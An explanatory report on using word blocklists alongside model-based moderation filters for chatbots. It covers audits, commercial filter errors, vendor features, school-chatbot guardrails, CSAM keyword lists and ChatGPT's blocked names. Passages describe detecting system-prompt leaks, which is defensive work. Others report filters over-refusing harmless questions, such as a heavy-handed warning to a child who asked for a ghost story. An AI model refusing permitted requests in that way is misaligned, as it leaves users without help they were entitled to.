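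The differences between groups are also hard to interpret, because the filters selected the sentences. Nearly every sentence mentioning Central America in this set contained an entry from Shutterstock's list, which suggests that many came from pornographic pages. The guard models may have flagged them for their sexual content rather than for the region. Sexual content could also explain part of the gap between women and men.

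Even so, the guard models showed much the same pattern as Shutterstock's list, flagging more of the sentences about transgender people, women and Central America. Using this list alongside one of these models would mostly add to the model's existing bias. Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, because its slurs mostly target other groups.

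Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the data filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept came from a review that praises a drag queen character and a young lesbian, whom it calls a "baby dyke".

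The auditors deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures don't mean that nine in ten of the systems' decisions are wrong in general. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but two people can't represent the range of opinion about harm. The text also came from web pages, not chatbots, and the guard models received each sentence as if a user had typed it.

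### Why kappa doesn't give marginal recall

These kappas alone don't show what a list would add to a model. Kappa measures agreement on all texts, including harmless ones, and doesn't account for which system is right, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the list catches different things, nor high agreement that it is redundant.

In the worked example, the model flags 189 outputs and the list flags 125, with 45 in common. These counts give a kappa of 0.28, close to the audit's figure for Shutterstock's list and Llama Guard. The table compares this with another case that has the same counts and therefore the same kappa.

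| | Flagged by both | Flagged by the list only | Wrongful blocks per extra catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked example | 24 abusive, 21 harmless | 1 abusive, 79 harmless | 79 |
| Alternative | 15 abusive, 30 harmless | 10 abusive, 70 harmless | 7 |

If the list instead catches every abusive output that the model misses, its marginal recall is 10% rather than 1%, but nobody could distinguish the two cases by kappa.

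Hatebase's weak agreement with the guard models is just as ambiguous. The list may catch slurs that the models miss, or it may mostly flag harmless sentences. Davidson and colleagues found that only 5% of tweets with a Hatebase term were hate speech, which makes the second explanation more likely, though they collected the tweets using the unrefined list.

Kappa also changes with the share of texts that each system flags. The audit's set consisted of every sentence that a data filter had flagged plus a sample of the rest, so flagged sentences made up about a quarter of it. They would be much rarer in ordinary text, and the kappas would probably be different. The published counts for the two parts add up to 329,869 sentences, but the audit gives the total as 308,308, so the exact values may be a little off.

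### What commercial filters miss

A blocklist could add a lot if trained filters missed abuse that contains well-known slurs. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) studied the errors of five commercial moderation services. Between March and August 2024 they sent the services about five million queries built from four datasets, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for ToxiGen, where most of the hate is implicit, and HateXplain, whose short posts contain mostly explicit hate.

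| Service | ToxiGen: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google Natural Language | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| OpenAI moderation | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

Every service missed at least a third of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. OpenAI's may have missed more than the 33% shown in the table. Hartmann and colleagues also report that it was right on 70% of the ToxiGen statements, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

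As with Twitch's AutoMod, adding a slur list wouldn't fix the missed hate in ToxiGen, because hardly any of its statements contain a slur. On HateXplain, the services caught most of the explicit hate but wrongly flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless posts. A blocklist veto can't remove any of those false positives and would add more.

Group names strongly affected the services' decisions. Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision by hiding words and measuring the change in score. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" made harmless texts more likely to be flagged, and words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped hateful texts pass. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

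When sentences differed only in which group they named, most services gave a higher hate score to those naming a marginalised group than to those naming a dominant one. The gap was largest for LGBTQ people, but for Latino people it was often reversed. A slur list has an advantage here because it ignores ordinary group names unless someone has added them.

Two of the researchers read 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and 1,086 hateful ones that they had missed, and recorded the likely cause of each mistake. Their results for the missed texts give a rough idea of how much a list could recover:

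- Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the causes, depending on the service.
- Unfamiliar names for the targeted group accounted for 8% to 15%.
- Altered spellings accounted for 3% at most.

A slur list could help with some of the unfamiliar names, such as a well-known antisemitic slur that Amazon's service failed to recognise. But many of the names were new and wouldn't be on a list. Amazon missed 20% of the hate in HateXplain. If 15% of those misses involved unfamiliar names and a list caught all of them, recall would rise from 80% to 83%. The gain would be smaller for the other services.

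These services may have changed since 2024, and ToxiGen's statements came from a language model rather than people, but more recent tests find similar weaknesses. *HateBench* found that detectors struggled with hate speech written by newer language models, which have a wider vocabulary. The wider vocabulary would also make that speech harder for a word list to catch. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that moderators built on large language models still had trouble with subtle hate speech and with implicit gender and racial bias.

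### Nobody seems to have measured marginal recall directly

No published study seems to measure how much abuse a word list catches that a current guard model misses. Studies of systems that use both usually report results for the whole system. *PLLuM*, for instance, reports 94% accuracy for its classifiers, keyword engine and language-model checks together.

Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, came closer to measuring what a blocklist adds. Their filter for school chatbots checks students' questions against about 20,000 keywords and then with a trained classifier. They tested the main parts of the system separately, and the part that checks questions gave the largest improvement in detecting toxic messages. That part includes both the keyword list and the classifier, so the test can't separate their effects.

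A company that already runs both filters could easily measure what the blocklist adds. It would run both on a large random sample of past outputs and give reviewers only those that the blocklist flagged and the model passed. The reviewers shouldn't know why these outputs were selected, since people who expect abuse may see more of it.

At the rates in the worked example, reviewers would read 800 of 100,000 outputs and find about ten abusive ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of between about 40 and 165 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. A sample of 10,000 outputs would be too small, because reviewers would expect to find only one abusive output and could easily find none or three.

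This count is enough to check the break-even condition. To calculate marginal recall as a percentage, the company also needs people to label a random sample of everything, including what both filters passed.

The company should repeat the count whenever it changes either filter or the chatbot. A better guard model would probably leave the list with less to add, and a chatbot that swears more freely would produce more harmless text that matches the list.

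## Where deployed systems put blocklists, and which terms they can hold

Cloud companies offer blocklists mainly so that customers can ban words of their own choosing. Microsoft tells developers that its trained filters are enough for most content moderation, and suggests a custom list for terms specific to their product. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, Amazon's word filters can block profanity and the names of competitors or products. A list can enforce a ban on a competitor's name much more reliably than a ban on abuse, because the first is a rule about a specific word. However, a supermarket that listed its competitor Target might also block the ordinary word "target".

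### Three commercial word filters

| Service | What an entry can be | Size limit | What happens on a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure OpenAI | An exact term or a pattern | 10,000 terms per list | The service rejects the prompt or cuts off the reply |
| Azure AI Content Safety | A term of up to 128 characters | 10,000 terms across all lists | The service reports the match to the developer's program |
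| Amazon Bedrock | An exact word or a phrase of up to three words | 10,000 custom entries, plus Amazon's own profanity list | The service substitutes a message the developer wrote, or only reports the match |

Azure OpenAI, which gives developers access to OpenAI's models, returns an error instead of an answer if a user's prompt contains a listed term. If the term appears in the model's reply, the service cuts the reply off at that point but reports the request as successful. A program that checks only for errors would then show the user a partial answer with no explanation, so it also has to check the field that gives the reason the reply ended.

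In Microsoft's sample record, that reply includes the name of the list that matched, but not the entry. If one list held thousands of terms, a developer would struggle to find which one had blocked an answer. Several short lists, one for each purpose, would make this easier.

Azure AI Content Safety analyses text and leaves the developer to decide whether to block it. Microsoft's sample response shows the matched blocklist entry next to the model's severity scores, so the list works as a floor only if the developer writes code that blocks on every match. In March 2025, Sadiq (2025) asked on Microsoft's question site for a ready-made list that would catch "obvious bad words", and a moderator replied that customers get a default content filter but no default blocklist. Many developers will presumably download a public list, such as Shutterstock's, compiled for another purpose.

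Bedrock customers can turn on a profanity list with one setting. Amazon updates this list continually, which saves customers work but removes some of the predictability that makes lists attractive. An answer that passed last month could fail today even if the customer has changed nothing. Bedrock's limit of three words per phrase also rules out most threats. "I am coming after you and your family" has eight words, and no three consecutive words from it would make a sensible entry.

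Sample code can spread unsuitable blocklist entries. AWS Labs demonstrates Bedrock's word filter by adding the word "drugs". A developer who copied that line into a pharmacy's chatbot would block many of the conversations the chatbot was built to handle.

### Keyword checks for leaked instructions

Anthropic's documentation suggests keyword checks for a different purpose, detecting when a chatbot reveals the hidden instructions that developers usually give it, as sometimes happens. In the older edition of *Content moderation*, the code tests for such leaks by lowercasing a reply and searching it for banned terms. Anthropic's sample instructions forbid the words "foo" and "bar" and any discussion of who made the model. The sample reply breaks all of these rules by stating that it contains neither "foo" nor "bar" and that Anthropic created the model.

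Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak*, part of its current documentation, still recommends searching replies for keywords or patterns that might indicate a leak. Its main example is a financial assistant with a secret formula for profit. The assistant removes the value of shares paid to staff from overheads, then subtracts the remaining overheads and the cost of goods from revenue. When a user supplies revenue of $100 million, goods at $40 million, overheads of $30 million and staff shares of $5 million, the assistant answers $35 million without mentioning the formula.

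That answer reveals the formula without containing any keyword that would indicate a leak. Subtracting 40 and 30 from 100 leaves 30, and the user can see that the extra 5 matches the staff shares. Adding "staff shares" to the blocklist wouldn't help, and it would block harmless replies that repeated the user's own figures.

A much better blocklist entry is a random 20-character code that the developer places in the model's hidden instructions. No harmless reply will contain the code, so a match means the model has copied that part of its instructions. The check still misses leaks in which the model paraphrases the instructions.

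### A keyword list for a school chatbot

Most published systems come with little explanation of how their blocklist words were chosen. Fei and colleagues give more detail about the Educational Guardrail System (EGS), their filter for school chatbots. They started with about 20,000 harmful keywords, including disguised spellings. Blocking every question that contained one of them would have stopped many harmless questions, so they ranked the keywords and let only the top group block a question without further checks.

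The ranking uses a smoothed odds ratio, which compares how common a keyword is in unsafe and safe texts:

*S* = [(*U* + *α*) / (*U*′ + *α*)] ÷ [(*H* + *α*) / (*H*′ + *α*)]

*U* is the number of unsafe texts that contain the keyword, and *U*′ is the number that don't. *H* and *H*′ are the same counts for safe texts. The constant *α*, usually 1, prevents division by zero when a keyword never appears in a safe text.

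Suppose a team has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts. A keyword found in 80 unsafe texts and one safe text scores (81/921) ÷ (2/1,000), or about 44. A keyword found in 80 unsafe and 60 safe texts scores (81/921) ÷ (61/941), or about 1.4. A score of 1 means the keyword is equally common in both sets.

The constant also keeps rare words from reaching the top by luck. Without it, a word that appeared in one unsafe text and no safe ones would have an infinite score instead of a score of about 2.

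Most of a high-scoring keyword's matches can still be safe questions, because the formula doesn't account for how rare unsafe questions are. If one question in 1,000 is unsafe, a million questions include 1,000 unsafe ones and 999,000 safe ones. The keyword that scored 44 would appear in about 80 of the unsafe questions and 999 of the safe ones, so 93% of its blocks would be mistakes.

Fei and colleagues tried using the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the ranking, and the top 5%, about 1,000 keywords, gave the best F1 score. Experts then reviewed those keywords, also using feedback from real use. The final list has 350 terms, including some the reviewers added, so they must have removed at least 650 of the roughly 1,000 keywords. "Hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" all scored high, but students also use them in questions about civics, law and health, such as "What is the difference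 between free speech and hate speech?"

A student's question goes through the system as follows:

1. If the question contains one of the 350 terms, the system blocks it at once.
2. Otherwise, a classifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for harm, and the highest score counts for the whole question. The system blocks questions that score above 0.92 and treats those at 0.04 or below as safe.
3. The system checks the question for the remaining keywords only after the classifier has read it in context.
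4. If the classifier's score falls between the two thresholds, a small language model sorts the question into one of seven kinds of risk, or a safe fallback. The chatbot then answers with special instructions for that kind.
5. A second classifier reads the chatbot's answer in blocks of 512 tokens and stops it if any block seems harmful.

Fei and colleagues do not make clear what a match in step 3 does. If it blocks the question, the other 19,650 or so keywords can still override the classifier, and reading the context first makes little difference.

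The gap between the two thresholds is very wide, so for most doubtful questions the system changes how the chatbot answers instead of refusing. When a user asked for urban horror stories, the chatbot with EGS warned that they might cause anxiety and suggested talking to a family member, teacher or counsellor. That reply is heavy-handed for a child who wanted a ghost story, but it is more informative than an error message.

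The keyword list checks only the students' questions. If the chatbot insulted a student who had asked something innocent, only the second classifier could stop it. The published tests don't separate the list's contribution from the classifier's, but Fei and colleagues report that the 350 terms overlap by less than 1% with the keywords in their test sets. The low overlap makes it less likely that they fitted the list to the tests, but it also suggests that the hard-block terms rarely came up and that other parts of the filter produced most of the gain.

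EGS had a lower F1 score than Qwen3Guard (0.904 against 0.951) on XSTest, a set of questions for testing whether a filter refuses too much. Fei and colleagues attribute this to their deliberately stricter standard for children.

### Checking questions or answers

A modern chatbot answers many alarming questions safely, but a filter on questions prevents those answers. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, using Microsoft's trained content-safety classifier. Annotators wrote 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, many of them harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. People then judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was relevant.

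| Where the classifier checked | Prompts that got a safe, relevant answer | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Answers only | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Questions only | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Questions and answers | 45.8% | 0.96% |

Checking only the questions let through about half as many harmful answers as checking only the answers, but left about half the users without a useful reply. The gap would be much smaller in ordinary use, where most questions are safe. In a replay of 150,454 real prompts, the changes were in the same direction but at much lower rates.

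A word list applied to questions has the same problem, though Hu and colleagues didn't test one. A list that includes "suicide" would block a teenager who asks how to help a friend who talks about suicide, a question a good chatbot would answer well. Systems where the model can act, for example by sending an email, still need a filter on questions, because the harm may be done by the time an answer appears.

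### Child-safety terms

Some of the largest lists cover the language that people use to find or trade child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thorn, a charity that builds tools against child sexual abuse, offers a free collection of more than 37,000 words and phrases in several languages (*Introducing the CSAM Keyword Hub*, 2024). Online platforms contributed the terms. Companies must apply for access, so the list isn't public like Shutterstock's. Secrecy makes sense because a public copy would help offenders search and avoid detection.

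Thorn suggests using the terms to estimate how common the problem is on a platform, block searches, help train classifiers, and block prompts to and responses from generative AI tools. It has used machine-learning models to sort the terms into five tiers by how likely a match is to reveal a real violation. Platforms can switch sets of terms on and off.

Thorn cautions that its matches are exact but still need further investigation for context. A survivor describing what happened to her, a parent asking about warning signs and a moderator writing a report may all use the same words as an offender. Thorn doesn't publish the precision of any tier, and it sells other detection tools, so it has a commercial reason to present the list as a starting point. But its caution is consistent with what is known about other lists.

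Wrongly reporting someone for child abuse does far more harm than wrongly blocking a search, which is a small inconvenience. A platform could let the top tier block searches and send matches from the lower tiers to trained reviewers. If it used Bedrock, it would have to choose among the terms anyway, because Bedrock accepts only 10,000 custom entries.

Context hardly matters for some lists of banned items, such as those used in image matching. Anthropic compares hashes of images that users upload with databases of hashes of known CSAM. Each entry identifies one particular image that is illegal in nearly any setting, whereas a keyword matches every sentence that contains it, whatever the context.

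### Keyword lists in Chinese regulation

Some companies keep keyword lists because regulators expect them to. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets safety requirements for generative AI services offered to the public and supports their registration process. It requires companies to filter all training data before use and lists keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as possible methods.

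This standard draws on a technical document of February 2024, which has a section headed "Keyword Library" in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A draft Chinese standard for training data, also translated by CSET, has an appendix of requirements for keyword libraries and classification models. The draft marks the appendix "normative", meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. The risks in the draft include discrimination and content that violates "socialist core values", so such a library serves political censorship as well as protection from abuse. A company that must keep one can't drop it even if it catches little that a model misses.

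Several rules in the 2025 standard work badly with crude keyword matching. For example, a company may not collect data from a source if a sample shows that more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and it may use keywords to take the sample. Shutterstock's list matched about 8% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues examined in C4. A company that counted every match with that list as a violation would have to reject a typical slice of the English-language web, although many of the matching pages were harmless.

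At least 90% of a model's answers in a test must be free of the 31 listed risks. The answers are assessed before any other processing, so a company can't reach 90% by putting a blocklist on the output. The standard also requires the service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. Refusing a harmless history question because it contains a blocked keyword would break that rule. In its introduction, CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the competition among Chinese AI companies.

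### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

The best-known failure of a hard block on a chatbot's output involved people's names. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write "David Mayer". Whenever an answer reached the name, it stopped with an error message. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it.

Users found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier made false accusations about both men. OpenAI didn't publish the rule, but checking the output against a list of banned strings would produce this behavior.

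A false accusation of a crime can do serious damage, so the company had a good reason to act. But the block also stopped every true statement about the two men, including the correction of the original error, and every answer about other people with the same names. Outsiders could also interfere by putting a blocked name in a document, because ChatGPT would break off if its summary repeated the name. A model-based check on accusations against named people would have been slower and less certain, but it would have targeted the harm itself.

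### What to do after a match

Besides stopping the answer, the older Anthropic guide suggests asking the model for a new reply or telling the user about the problem.

| Response | What the user gets | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block | An error message or part of an answer | Harmless answers are lost |
| Rewrite | A new answer | The new wording may keep the hostility |
| Mask | The answer with the word hidden | The rest of the text is unchanged |
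| Escalate | The answer, if a model or person approves it | Delay, and the list is no longer a floor |
| Log | The original answer | No protection at the time |

In Hu and colleagues' study, rewriting flagged answers worked better than only blocking them. When the classifier flagged an answer, a small language model wrote a replacement, which the system blocked if the classifier flagged it too. With blocking alone, 120 of the 1,250 prompts went unanswered, although only 16 of the blocked answers were harmful. With rewriting, three prompts went unanswered, and people judged all 117 replacements safe and relevant. The share of prompts that got a safe, relevant answer rose from 85.7% to 95.0%. Routing and rewriting took 0.47 seconds on average, not counting the checks.

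The number of harmful answers that users saw stayed at 30, because the classifier had not flagged those answers and so they were not rewritten. Some replacements on subjects close to self-harm left out information about where to get help. Of the 109 replacements that Hu and colleagues examined closely, 72 were refusals, though polite and specific ones.

Rewriting an answer to satisfy a blocklist can hide abuse without removing it. If the new answer only has to avoid listed words, the model can replace a slur with a polite phrase and keep the insult, as MinTox sometimes did in translation. The new answer should therefore go through the model-based filter as well as the list.

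Masking works best when the string is the only problem. In a demonstration by AWS, Bedrock masks a hotel guest's name, email address and booking number in its final response and leaves the rest readable. Bedrock's word filters don't offer masking, so a developer who wants to show "n-word" in place of the slur has to code that replacement separately.

Human review is too slow for a live conversation but works for posts and repeated behaviour. Anthropic's current guide suggests blocking high-risk messages automatically and sending users who write many medium-risk ones to human review. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends limiting or banning users who keep trying to get past the safeguards. Counting keyword matches would be a poor basis for a ban, because a historian of racism might produce more of them than an abuser does.

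The easiest way to test a new entry is to log its matches. Bedrock lets a developer set a word's action to "NONE", which reports each match without blocking anything. After a few weeks, the developer can read the matches and decide whether the word needs a stronger response.

### When the model-based filter disappears

A list can act as a backup only if it keeps running when the model-based filter stops. A filter from MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting other programs, calls Azure AI Content Safety for both the trained classifier and the customer's blocklists. The customer can set it to "fail open", which lets text through when the call to Azure fails. An outage would then remove the list along with the model. To provide a floor, the list has to run somewhere else, such as on the company's own server.

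The shutdown of Perspective API will soon test how operators have combined blocklists with model-based filters. According to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and customers will get no direct help moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) draws lessons from researchers' dependence on this single proprietary model, which changed over time without version numbers.

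A forum that still relies on Perspective on 1 January will start getting errors instead of scores. If its software publishes comments when a score is missing, only the blocklist will remain. In the worked example, that would mean catching 25 of the 100 abusive outputs instead of 91. The share could be higher on social media, where the lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues tested caught between a third and three quarters of the abuse, depending on the dataset.

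Those results came from a broad lexicon, though. A list limited to terms with almost no harmless uses would be tolerable in daily use, but it would be much shorter and catch less, making it a weak backup for the model. A company could keep two lists, a short one that always blocks and a longer one that holds posts for review only while the model is down.

This would be reasonable for an outage of a few hours. Operators have known about Perspective's closure since at least February, and they can replace the service with another classifier or a language model. The forum still keeps its list, since a copy on its own server doesn't depend on the company that compiled it.

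### Tests for a hard-block entry

A hard block stops the text on every match, with no second opinion. Few terms deserve that.

An entry should have very few harmless uses, and checking this takes a large sample. If a developer will accept a term that blocks one harmless answer in 100,000, they need about 300,000 answers without a harmless match to be 95% confident that the term meets this limit. Finding no harmless match in 1,000 answers shows very little, because a term that appears in one answer in 1,000 would be absent from such a sample 37% of the time.

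The acceptable false-positive rate for each entry also has to fall as the list grows. If each entry wrongly stops one harmless answer in 100,000, and no two entries stop the same answer, then 350 entries stop 0.35% of harmless answers and 10,000 entries stop 10%. Most entries on a long list appear in fewer answers than that, but nobody can review 10,000 entries carefully.

A blocklist should also hold only terms that would do serious harm if missed. A leaked password or a child-safety term clearly qualifies, but "idiot" doesn't. The term must be one the model-based filter might miss, since blocking a word the model always catches only adds false positives.

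A blocklist entry should have a stable spelling. The address of a scam website is a good entry because the link stops working if anyone changes a letter, although a link-shortening service can hide it. A bank card number has a fixed length but may contain spaces, so the blocklist needs a pattern to match it. Coded terms are poor entries because the people who use them can switch to another word.

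Each entry needs a named owner and a review date. The owner should be able to explain why the term is there and remove it when somebody complains. Azure AI Content Safety has a description field for each entry, where a developer could record the owner and review date. The sample requests for Azure OpenAI and Bedrock have no such field for individual entries, and none of the three services' samples includes an expiry date, so developers have to keep this record themselves. On the review date, the owner should look at recent matches and delete the entry if most are harmless or if the model now catches the harmful ones.

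| Possible entry | Harmless uses | Harm if missed | Spelling | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random code in hidden instructions | None | Depends on the instructions | Stable | Block |
| Known scam address | Warnings about the scam | High | Stable | Mask |
| Notorious slur in an app for young children | Few that need the full word | High | Fairly stable | Mask or rewrite |
| Top-tier child-safety term in a search box | Some research and reporting | Very high | Changes over time | Block the search and send to a reviewer |
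| Name of a person the model has defamed | Many | High | Fairly stable | Check with a model |
| "Hate speech" or "drugs" | Very many | Low | Stable | Leave off the list |

The random code comes closest to passing every test, but it has nothing to do with abuse, and the harm from a miss depends on what the hidden instructions contain. The slur in the children's app also comes close because of the app's audience, but the same slur would fail in a general chatbot.
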